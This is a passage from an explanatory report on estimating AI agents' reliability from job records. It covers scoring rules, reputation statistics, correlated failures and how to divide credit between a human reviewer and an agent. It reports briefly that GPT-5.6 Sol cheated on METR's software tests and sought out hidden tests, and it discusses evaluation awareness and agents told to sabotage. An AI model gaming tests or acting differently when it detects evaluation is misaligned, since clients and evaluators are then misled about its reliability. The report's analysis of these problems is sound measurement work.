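Every row uses the same model and runs, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. One reason is that the test has few long tasks. Only 5 of 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Dropping the runs with cheating left no data for several of the informative long tasks. Based on other evidence, METR thinks the model is not far ahead of its rivals, which fits the lowest estimate best.

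A client who wants correct accounts should count cheating as failure, since the 40 dollars are still missing. But this rule can underrate an agent's ability, because the agent might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. Dropping runs with cheating has the same fault as leaving out abandoned jobs. The best entry would record "passed by a forbidden method" as a separate outcome, so that each relying party can decide how to count it. It should also include the instructions, because METR believes their exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. Cheating that nobody detects counts as success under all three rules.

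The scoring rule affects results even when nobody cheats. Yi and colleagues report both the share of criteria that a piece of work meets and whether it meets every critical and important one. Work that meets nine of ten criteria scores 90 percent on the first measure but fails the second if the unmet criterion is critical or important. A platform that switched from one measure to the other could make every agent on it look better or worse, even if their work stayed the same.

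To make checks harder to game, Chishti and colleagues suggest generating new tests as needed and assigning reviewers at random. For the bookkeeping platform, this could mean that a second accountant redoes five accounts a month and the pair doesn't know in advance which five. (Later sections deal with deliberate falsification of the record itself.)

### Merged code as a measure of success

Software teams already keep detailed records of outcomes. A programmer or an agent proposes a change in a pull request, colleagues may review it, and the team either merges it into the shared code or rejects it. If a merged change causes trouble, someone can revert it, which means undoing it with another change. Merges and reverts are dated, carry names, and are easy to count, so they are a tempting measure of an agent's reliability.

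He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied these measures at a company that strongly promoted AI use. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per developer had roughly doubled, and about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Quality had barely changed by these two measures: the merge rate had fallen from 91 to 85 percent, and reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before.

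But the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment. The share that review software examined rose from about 19 to 84 percent. A merge in 2026 was therefore less likely than before to mean that a colleague had studied the change, much as a five-star rating in 2015 was less likely to mean excellent work.

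Reverts should be better evidence, because they come after people have used the code. He and colleagues also looked for follow-up repairs. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers had no data on which bugs were fixed, so they couldn't tell whether the faults were old or introduced by AI. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that their short-term measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

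Other evidence on later repair is mixed. He et al. cite Popescu et al., who found that developers rewrite agent-written code more often than other code, and Borg et al., who found in a controlled experiment that code written with AI help was no harder for developers to build on later. Frequent rewriting could mean that the code was bad, or only that the project was moving fast.

How quickly a change is accepted is also a poor sign of its quality. Both *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merge agents' pull requests faster than people's. The second paper suggests that agents' changes may be smaller and easier to assess. But at their own company, He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar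 size by the same author in the same month. A quick merge may therefore reflect the kind of task an agent received rather than how well the agent did it.

Studies also disagree about how often anyone reviews the work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the typical project reviewed almost everything it merged, whether from agents or people. That study calculated a rate for each project first to keep a few huge projects from dominating the result, which may explain part of the difference. Among projects that skipped some reviews, the unreviewed share of agents' changes ranged from 25 percent for bug fixes to 69 percent for tests, which suggests that teams focus their reviews on riskier changes.

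*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations that work on AI, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a typical gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active contributors may account for most of it. An agent's merge rate could likewise depend mostly on whose projects it works in. A client who is offered "95 percent merged" as proof of reliability should ask who reviewed the changes, whether the reviewers wrote any comments, and how long ago the changes were merged.

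## What a record says about reliability

Even if every verdict in the record is right, the 200 accounts are only a sample. A pair that gets 93 percent of accounts right in the long run could easily have got 190 of these 200 right, and so could a pair that gets 96 percent right. The client needs an estimate of how likely the pair is to get account 201 right, and some idea of how far off that estimate might be.

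### From a count to an estimate

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, derive both from standard probability theory. Let p be the pair's unknown long-run success rate. Before seeing any jobs, they treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). If the jobs are independent, a particular sequence of s successes and f failures has probability pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. After seeing the record, they weight each value of p by this expression, so values that make the record more likely count for more.

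The weights add up to s!f!/(s + f + 1)! over all values of p. Dividing each weight by this total gives a probability distribution, the beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. Its average is the expected success rate. Replacing s with s + 1 in the total and dividing by the original total gives this average, which simplifies to (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

For 190 successes and 10 failures, the formula gives 191/202, or 94.6 percent. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. These barely change the estimate after 200 jobs, but they put an agent with no jobs at 50 percent and an agent with one successful job at 67 percent. Records of similar pairs can supply a more realistic starting point, as a later section explains.

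The distribution also gives a range for the failure rate.

| Record | Expected success rate | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 90.9% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| 190 of 200 | 94.6% | 2.8% to 9.0% |
| 1,900 of 2,000 | 95.0% | 4.1% to 6.0% |

All three pairs would display a score of 95 percent, but the first might fail on almost one account in four, while the third almost certainly fails on fewer than one in sixteen. At the larger sizes, narrowing the interval to about a third of its width takes ten times as many jobs.

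Jøsang and Ismail also let a client split her verdict, for instance by counting an account with one trivial error as half a success and half a failure. A platform can give more weight to valuable jobs so that trivial ones don't dominate the rating. But a large account with a weight of ten narrows the interval as much as ten small accounts would, although the client has seen only one outcome.

### Discounting old jobs

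The method so far gives a result from January as much weight as one from last week, which makes little sense if the agent has changed since. Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before adding each new result, the platform multiplies its running totals of successes and failures by λ, so a job followed by k others counts as λᵏ of a job.

In one example, a party receives 25 good reports and then 25 bad ones. If all reports count equally, the expected success rate is 50 percent. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it is about 14 percent, because the good reports have lost almost all their weight.

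Giving older jobs less weight shrinks the effective record. The weights 1 + λ + λ² + … total at most 1/(1 − λ), which is 50 jobs for a factor of 0.98, so the pair's 200 accounts would count as about 49. If the 10 failures were spread evenly, the interval for the failure rate would widen from about 3–9 percent to about 2–15 percent. Further jobs would hardly narrow it, because old jobs would lose weight as fast as new ones added it. Even an agent that never failed could not score above 98.1 percent.

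Suppose the operator switches to a cheaper model after account 200, and the pair then closes 17 of the next 20 accounts correctly. Without a forgetting factor, the estimate is still 93.7 percent. With a factor of 0.98, it falls to about 90 percent. A fresh record of those 20 accounts gives 81.8 percent, but the interval for the failure rate is roughly 5 to 36 percent. A separate record for each version is therefore better when the platform knows when the model changed, and a forgetting factor is more useful when nobody announced the change.

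### Records without a failure

Another pair might have closed 200 accounts without a correction. The 95 percent upper bound on their failure rate is then about 1.5 percent. If each job fails with probability p, the chance of n clean jobs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

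According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety staff use this rule, as regulators require, when a side effect never appeared in a trial. The paper notes that the rule can suggest a higher frequency than the true one. The result should be read as a ceiling, not an estimate. A new pair with 20 clean accounts has a failure rate ceiling of about 15 percent because its record is short, but it may hardly ever fail.

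The rule also works for subgroups. If only 12 of the 200 clean accounts involved payroll, the ceiling for payroll accounts is 3/12, or 25 percent. The approximation is rough for such small numbers, and the exact figure is 22 percent. For a client with 30 employees to pay, the payroll ceiling matters more than the 1.5 percent for all accounts.

A pair needs to complete about 30,000 jobs in a row without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. At four jobs a week, that would take 144 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 jobs.

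### Common errors and rare disasters

A client can live with a common error such as a misfiled oven, but she may worry more about an agent that deletes her records or pays a large forged invoice. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could demonstrate extremely low failure rates for software, such as the aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

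If an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the odds of another 1,000 are therefore only even. For even odds of a billion more, someone would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

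Finding and repairing faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the expected time to the next failure was 289 after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. That is less than a fourfold improvement, but total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so testers remove them first, and the faults that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

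An agent's record has the same limitation. Two hundred accounts will almost certainly reveal a fault that spoils one account in 20, but they have only a 1 percent chance of revealing one that spoils one in 20,000. An operator who rewrites the agent's instructions after an error could also introduce a worse fault, and only further jobs will show whether that happened.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

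That assumes no deaths. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. The 96 comes from (1.96/0.2)², where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95 percent confidence. The bookkeeper and his agent would also need to observe about 96 failures, because precision depends mainly on the number of failures. They have 10, which gives their failure rate only to within about 60 percent. To estimate it to within 20 percent, they would need about 1,900 accounts.

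Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a record with no deaths. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but it doesn't yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes alone. At the 2013 national rate, there would have been about three deaths over that distance with human drivers, so even a record with no deaths would only just count as evidence of an improvement.

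The injury figures also depend on how Waymo estimates what human drivers would have done. For example, it raises the human injury-crash figure by 32 percent to allow for crashes that drivers don't report. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, close to the company's own result. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the IIHS president still warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

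One objection to this arithmetic is that it counts only the miles driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, a co-author of a later re-analysis of Kalra and Paddock argues that developers take precautions that justify some confidence in a car before it goes on the road, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. But the co-author concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the prior confidence. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result in 1993. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program has even odds of running for a million hours, someone essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

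When judging the risk of rare disasters, a client should put more weight on what damage the agent could do than on its record. An agent with no access to her bank account can't use it to pay a forged invoice. If she keeps a backup that the agent can't reach, she can restore any backed-up files that it deletes.

### Comparing two agents

An overall failure rate can hide large differences between kinds of work. The IIHS found that Waymo's cars crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers overall, but Clubic reports that their crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher. When two agents are compared, the one with the lower overall failure rate can even be the less reliable one.

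| | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 882 of 900 (98%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 942 of 1,000 (94.2%) |
| Agent B | 198 of 200 (99%) | 600 of 800 (75%) | 798 of 1,000 (79.8%) |

B is better at both easy and hard jobs, but A's overall score is more than 14 points higher because nine-tenths of A's jobs were easy. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It could easily happen on a real platform, because clients with messy books have good reason to look for the best agent, which may then get harder jobs and a lower score.

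To compare the two, the client should apply each agent's success rates to her own mix of work. If nine in ten of her accounts are easy, she can expect 94.2 percent from A and 96.6 percent from B. If half are hard, she can expect 79 percent from A and 87 percent from B. The platform has to label jobs as easy or hard before the work begins, because operators who can choose the labels afterwards will tend to label their failures as hard.

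Chishti and colleagues propose a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. In their example, a client needs an expert security audit of software that controls 10 million dollars. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92 percent success rate, but its 10 security audits were checked by nothing stricter than an automated scanner. A newer agent has completed only 50 debugging jobs, with an 88 percent success rate, but it has done 30 security audits with an 85 percent success rate according to expert reviewers. Their system would ignore the debugging jobs and favour the newer agent.

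That seems right, although 30 audits are not many. An observed success rate of 85 percent over 30 jobs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 68 to 94 percent. Splitting a record by task type makes the comparison fairer but leaves less evidence for each type. If the platform split 200 accounts by industry, size and currency, it could end up with dozens of categories and only a handful of accounts in each.

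Small differences between agents are hard to detect even when the agents do the same work. A common standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 percent significance level. The client needs about 430 accounts from each agent to tell a 95 percent success rate from a 90 percent one by this standard, and about 2,200 from each to tell 95 percent from 93 percent.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark that compares AI agents' forecasts with prediction-market prices. Each forecast's error is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an average advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 forecasts, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. A platform that ranks agents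 by differences of a fraction of a percentage point is therefore probably ranking them mostly by luck.

### Copies that fail together

At four accounts a week, one agent would take 144 years to close the 30,000 clean accounts an operator needs. Running 100 copies at the same rate would cut that to 75 weeks, but the rule of three assumes that jobs fail independently, and jobs done by copies of one model don't fail independently.

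Even programs that aren't copies of each other can share faults. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write different versions of the same program to try to avoid this. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments found that this practice improves reliability, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently. The teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

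Copies of a single agent are likely to make the same mistakes. If one copy mistakes a supplier's credit notes for invoices, the others are likely to do so for every café that buys from that supplier. Work for 100 such cafés is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability than work for 100 unrelated clients.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. Suppose a group contains m similar jobs, and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the group's average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent jobs, because each job is correlated with the m − 1 others. This factor is the design effect, and dividing the number of jobs by it gives the effective sample size.

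For 1,000 jobs in ten groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in the same group, the effective sample is 1,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 92 jobs. At a 95 percent success rate, this increases the margin of error from about 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points. If one job in a group fails, another job in that group has a 14.5 percent chance of failing, compared with 5 percent for jobs overall.

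Adding jobs to a group soon stops helping, because a group of any size counts for at most 1/ρ independent jobs, which is 10 in this case. If the operator spread its 1,000 jobs over 100 groups of 10 instead, they would count for about 526 independent jobs. The 30,000 clean accounts, in groups of 100, would count for about 2,750, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 900, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that assumes independence. This correction is only approximate for failures this rare.

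The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. A platform could estimate the real figure by checking whether failures cluster by supplier, industry or accounting software, if it records these details for each job.

### Jobs unlike those in the record

The calculations so far assume that the next job resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. In 1993 they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, and no convincing way to measure how similar two projects are.

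The interval of 3 to 9 percent therefore covers only the uncertainty from a limited sample. Suppose the 200 earlier clients were all cafés, and a builder now wants to hire the pair. Unlike café customers, his customers pay in stages and hold back part of the price until they are satisfied. The formula gives him the same narrow interval as it gives another café, but it may be badly wrong for him.

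Higher stakes can also change who tries to cheat and how hard they try. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from rating each other favourably and partly from earlier honest sales. Those sales were evidence only of how the men behaved when they had less to gain from fraud. Likewise, an agent that has never paid a forged invoice may have worked only for clients that no forger thought worth targeting.

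Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of real inputs. With AI models, it also matters whether the model can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Practice accounts with invented company names and suspiciously tidy receipts might reveal the test. A model that recognises the test might work more carefully than usual or look for ways around the scoring, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it sought out METR's hidden tests.

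To check whether an agent performs differently on practice and real accounts, a platform can have a second accountant make surprise checks of real accounts and compare the results with those from practice accounts of similar difficulty. If the agent gets 95 percent of practice accounts right but only 90 percent of real ones, the platform will need about 430 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Until then, it should list the two sets of results separately, because combining 200 practice accounts with 200 real ones would narrow the interval without making it more accurate for clients.

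## Separating the human's part from the agent's

All the estimates so far are for the bookkeeper and the agent working together. The client who hopes to save the bookkeeper's fee needs an estimate for the agent alone, and a firm that wants to hire the bookkeeper needs one for him alone.

### One result, two unknowns

Suppose the bookkeeper only reviews. The agent's draft error rate, d, is the share of its drafts that are wrong before he sees them. His catch rate, c, is the share of those errors that he finds and corrects. An account then fails only if the draft is wrong and he misses the error, so the pair's failure rate is d × (1 − c). The pair failed on 5 percent of accounts, which fits all of these combinations:

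| Draft error rate | Catch rate | Failure rate of the pair | Failure rate of the agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 50% |

Statisticians call the two rates non-identifiable, because different values of them predict exactly the same results, however many accounts the pair closes.

The joint record gives the client an upper limit on the agent's own success rate, but almost no lower limit. The draft error rate must be at least 5 percent even if the bookkeeper caught no errors, so the agent alone can't succeed more than 95 percent of the time.

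Even the ceiling holds only if review never spoils correct work. A bookkeeper who applies last year's tax rule by mistake might change a correct entry to a wrong one. If s is the share of correct drafts that he makes wrong, the failure rate becomes d(1 − c) + (1 − d)s. Suppose the agent gets only 4 of 200 accounts wrong, and the bookkeeper fixes 2 of them but spoils 8 of the other 196. Ten accounts fail, as before, but the agent alone would have succeeded on 98 percent of them.

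The formula also assumes that the draft is entirely the agent's work. If the bookkeeper answers the agent's questions or tells it which suppliers the café uses, some of his work is in the draft. Without his help, the draft error rate would go up.

### Drafts, audits and solo jobs

The simplest remedy is to save each draft before the bookkeeper opens it. A second accountant can then mark the draft and the final account without knowing which is which. For the 200 accounts, she might find this:

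| | Final account right | Final account wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft right | 158 | 2 | 160 |
| Draft wrong | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

The joint record contains only the bottom row of the table. The other rows show that the agent made errors in 40 of 200 drafts, or 20 percent. The bookkeeper caught 32 of those 40 errors, or 80 percent, and introduced errors into 2 of the 160 correct drafts, or 1.25 percent. If the agent drafts as well without him, the client should expect it to get about 80 percent of accounts right on its own.

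The estimate of the catch rate is less precise than that of the draft error rate because it depends on only 40 drafts. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 65 to 90 percent. The estimate would be even less precise for a better agent, since a draft error rate of 5 percent would leave only 10 errors to base it on. The platform could plant errors in some drafts and count how many the bookkeeper finds. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's own mistakes, and somebody would have to remove the ones he misses before delivery.

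Marking every account twice is expensive, so the platform may prefer to audit a sample. It should choose the accounts at random. If it audits only those that clients complained about, it will find many of the bookkeeper's misses and few of his catches, and his catch rate will look too low.

The second accountant can miss errors too, but the platform can estimate how many they both missed, with the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose she independently checks the same 200 drafts and finds 30 wrong, and the bookkeeper also found 24 of those, or 80 percent. If he is equally good at finding the errors she missed, the 32 he found are 80 percent of the total, which is therefore about 40. Together they found 38, so they both missed about 2. The estimate is too low if everyone tends to miss the same subtle errors, which is quite likely in accounting.

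The platform could also give some accounts to the agent alone and some to the bookkeeper alone. The results would answer the client's question most directly, because they include any effect of having nobody to ask. The platform should again assign the accounts at random, so that neither gets the easier ones. The second accountant can correct the work before the client receives it. A useful answer takes many solo jobs, because even if the agent fails on 8 of 40 accounts, the interval for its failure rate is about 10 to 35 percent.

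### Rotating partners

A platform with many bookkeepers and agents can also learn from changes of partner. It could fit this model to the results:

logit P(success) = μ + person effect + agent effect + pair effect

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. A success rate of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, and 90 percent means 9 to 1. The term μ sets the average level. The person and agent effects measure how much each partner raises or lowers the odds across all their jobs, and the pair effect is whatever those two effects don't explain.

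Suppose the bookkeeper succeeds 95 percent of the time with his usual agent and 90 percent with another one, while a colleague succeeds 90 percent of the time with the usual agent. Replacing either partner multiplies the odds of success by 9/19. Without a pair effect, replacing both should multiply them by 9/19 twice, which gives odds of about 4.3 to 1, or a success rate of 81 percent. If the colleague and the other agent succeed 90 percent of the time, they work better together than their results with other partners suggest. Perhaps the colleague has learned where that agent often goes wrong.

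The method fails if everyone uses the same agent. The agent's effect is then part of every result, and the platform could add any number to that effect and subtract the same number from μ without changing any prediction. It could still rank the bookkeepers, but it would learn nothing about the agent. The method also fails if each bookkeeper always uses his own agent, because a good result could be due to either of them. It therefore requires that some people work with several agents and that harder jobs don't go systematically to particular partners. Estimating pair effects also takes many jobs per pair, and the next section deals with pairs that have only a few.

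Rotation also doesn't show how often an agent makes errors when it works alone, which matters to the client. If the bookkeeper fails on 5 percent of accounts with one agent and 10 percent with another, and catches the same share of both agents' errors, the second agent's draft error rate is twice the first's. But the two rates could be 10 and 20 percent, or 40 and 80. To find out how an agent does alone, the platform has to include solo jobs in the rotation.

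### Dividing the credit

Sometimes a platform wants to divide the credit for past work, for instance to split a bonus between the bookkeeper and the agent's operator. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A member's Shapley value is the average amount that member adds on joining the team, taken over every order in which the members could join.

Suppose the bookkeeper alone succeeds with probability 0.70, the agent alone with 0.60, and the two together with 0.95. If neither works, the probability of success is 0.

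| Who joins first | Bookkeeper adds | Agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Agent | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.525 | 0.425 |

The shares add up to 0.95, so the method assigns all the credit and no more. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) lists two further properties that make the division fair: members who contribute equally get equal shares, and a member who makes no difference gets nothing. A share can be negative if the team does better without that member.

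The calculation takes the solo success rates as inputs, so it can't recover them from a joint record. The shares also don't predict how either party will do with someone else. Suppose a colleague also succeeds 70 percent of the time alone, but misses most of the errors that this agent makes, so that together they reach only 75 percent. The agent's share is then the average of 0.05 and 0.60, or 0.325, whereas the same agent's share with the bookkeeper was 0.425.

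The shares also depend on what replaces an absent member. In the example, nothing does, but if the agent were unavailable, the platform would probably use a cheaper one. Suppose the cheaper agent succeeds 50 percent of the time alone and 85 percent with the bookkeeper. The better agent then adds 0.10 with or without the bookkeeper, so its share falls from 0.425 to 0.10. The bookkeeper's share is 0.35, and the remaining 0.50 is the success rate of the cheaper agent alone. An operator negotiating a bonus would prefer to assume no replacement, while the platform would prefer to assume the cheaper agent.

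Yang and colleagues propose a method for teams of AI agents that replaces absent members with a fixed substitute, which may do nothing or may be an older model. They also discuss how to assign blame after a failure. Existing methods for single models find the first error and mark every later step as wrong. In a team, this would penalise a member who tries to repair the damage, which is a reviewer's job. Their paper is theoretical and contains no evidence that the method works.

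### How well credit methods work for teams of agents

In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested credit methods on teams made up entirely of AI agents. The teams did planning, office work, web research and programming, and the researchers measured what happened when they removed an agent, gave it a different model, or rewrote its instructions. Each change divided the credit differently. When a coordinator ran the team, removal concentrated the credit on a few agents, because a team can hardly function without its coordinator. Changing the models spread the credit more evenly.

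*The Trace Is the State* (2026) makes the related objection that removing an agent also changes what every later agent receives. Likewise, if the bookkeeper normally starts from the agent's draft, removing the agent changes his job from reviewing accounts to writing them.

It would take less computing to ask an AI model what would have happened without a given member. Lu and colleagues tried this too, and compared the model's guesses with real runs. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, the guesses were wrong in 30 to 52 percent of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. A stronger model did no better. A platform should therefore be wary of asking a chatbot to read a finished account and estimate how much the bookkeeper contributed.

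A simpler real test removes one member at a time from the full team and records the change. In the bookkeeping example, this gives 0.35 for the bookkeeper and 0.25 for the agent. Lu and colleagues found that the test's rankings mostly agreed with Shapley rankings and took between about a half and a twelfth as much computation. But the test undervalues members who can stand in for each other. On the office tasks, two agents had the same role, so removing either one made almost no difference, and both appeared nearly worthless.

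Credit also depends on the measure of success. Lu and colleagues found that replacing the model used by the "specialist" in a team of medical agents slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy but improved the team's score on medical ethics more than any other single replacement. Similarly, a bookkeeper could deserve most of the credit for accuracy and none for speed.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, assign credit without any reruns. An AI model traces each scored point in the final answer back to the agents whose statements it drew on, and the credit for that point is divided among them. With three agents answering medical questions, the resulting ranking agreed well with a full Shapley calculation (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) and needed 86 percent fewer calls to the model. This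 test was a favourable case because it used a workflow where the ordinary Shapley value is well defined. In more complicated teams, they found agents that contributed little to the answer but could do great damage if they failed. The same may be true of a reviewer who rarely changes anything.

Other tests measure whether credit is useful rather than whether it is correct. *CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) had an AI model compare several runs of the same task and score each agent's contribution, then used the scores to improve the agents' instructions. The resulting team solved 42 percent of a set of programming problems, against 23 percent for the best rival method. It scored 82 percent on school mathematics, against 70 for the best rival. On questions that require combining several documents, it scored 12 percent, slightly below the best rival's 14. Each figure averages only three runs, and the programming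 results varied widely between them.

In *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Tritthart and Zehle (2026) used similar scores to choose team members from a pool of ten agents, six of which had instructions to sabotage the work. Their method excluded all six in each of three runs. Random search kept two saboteurs on average, yet its teams answered 58 percent of questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for the teams without saboteurs. A team's score may therefore reveal little about its members. Tritthart and Zehle didn't check their credits against human judgement, and they don't claim that the credits measure what each agent caused.

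None of these methods is easy to apply to a pair that includes a person. Researchers can run software agents on the same task as often as they like, leaving out a different one each time. But a bookkeeper who has already closed the café's June accounts will remember them the second time, so the platform has to compare his work on different accounts, and it needs many more accounts to do that.

### Experiments with people and agents

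Upwork's tests come closest to the bookkeeping example. Yi and colleagues gave the 322 Upwork jobs described earlier to agents running three models from 2025. A job counted as complete only if it met every critical and important criterion. Experts gave written feedback on each criterion, and the agents then retried the jobs they had failed.

| Model | Complete on first attempt | Complete after one round of feedback |
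|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

On the 51 accounting and consulting jobs, the completion rates rose from 31 to 42 percent, 15 to 24 percent and 21 to 31 percent respectively. Upwork's *Human+Agent Productivity Index* publicly describes the overall results as an increase of "up to 70%". This matches the figure for GPT-5, whose overall completion rate rose by 14 percentage points, a 71 percent increase from a low starting rate, though it still failed on two jobs in three after feedback.

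The experts may not account for all of the gain. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't let the agents retry the failed jobs without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt alone. The experts who gave the feedback also scored the results, and their comments addressed the same criteria that decided whether a job passed. Learning which criteria they had failed gave the agents an advantage they wouldn't have with an ordinary client.

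The design also couldn't detect harm from feedback. Jobs that passed the first time still counted as successes, and only failed jobs got another attempt, so the completion rate could never fall and the formula's spoil rate was fixed at zero.

Upwork concludes that the best results come from people and agents working together, but its experiment only compares agents that got feedback with agents that didn't. It didn't test freelancers working alone, and clients had already accepted a freelancer's work on every job. Upwork also has an interest in the conclusion because it sells freelancers' services. It deliberately chose simple jobs, 90 percent of them priced between $10 and $200, and says that most work on its marketplace is too complex or open-ended for agents.

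Toloka's *Tendem* (2025) compares a service of the same name with people working alone and with an AI agent. In Tendem, an agent does most of the work, and a human expert steps in when the agent is uncertain or the result needs checking. Toloka, which runs the service, tested it on 94 tasks such as collecting sales contacts and writing market research. Independent raters, who didn't know which system had produced which result, judged 74.5 percent of Tendem's results good, compared with 53.2 percent for Upwork freelancers and 40.4 percent for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent.

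The lead over the freelancers is too large to be chance, but it has several possible explanations. Toloka set the tasks and chose the freelancers, preferring the cheapest candidate with a job success score above 80 percent or a promising newcomer. The typical freelancer cost $50 and the typical Tendem task $32, but a few expensive tasks brought Tendem's average to $69, against $48 for the freelancers. Only one rater judged each task. The main limitation is that Toloka didn't run its own agent without the experts on these 94 tasks, so the results don't show how much the experts contributed. The 34-point lead over ChatGPT Agent, a different system, combines the effect of the experts with any difference between the two agents.

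Academic experiments have more often tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95 percent interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, creating content was one of the more promising uses.

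Those experiments predate today's agents, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor, uses AI agents to find studies and extract the numbers with minimal human supervision. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, it estimates the difference at −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. If results follow a bell curve, the average combined result would beat only about 36 percent of results from the better party alone. This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the new estimate doesn't establish that combinations have become worse over time. Errors by the agents could also affect the estimate.

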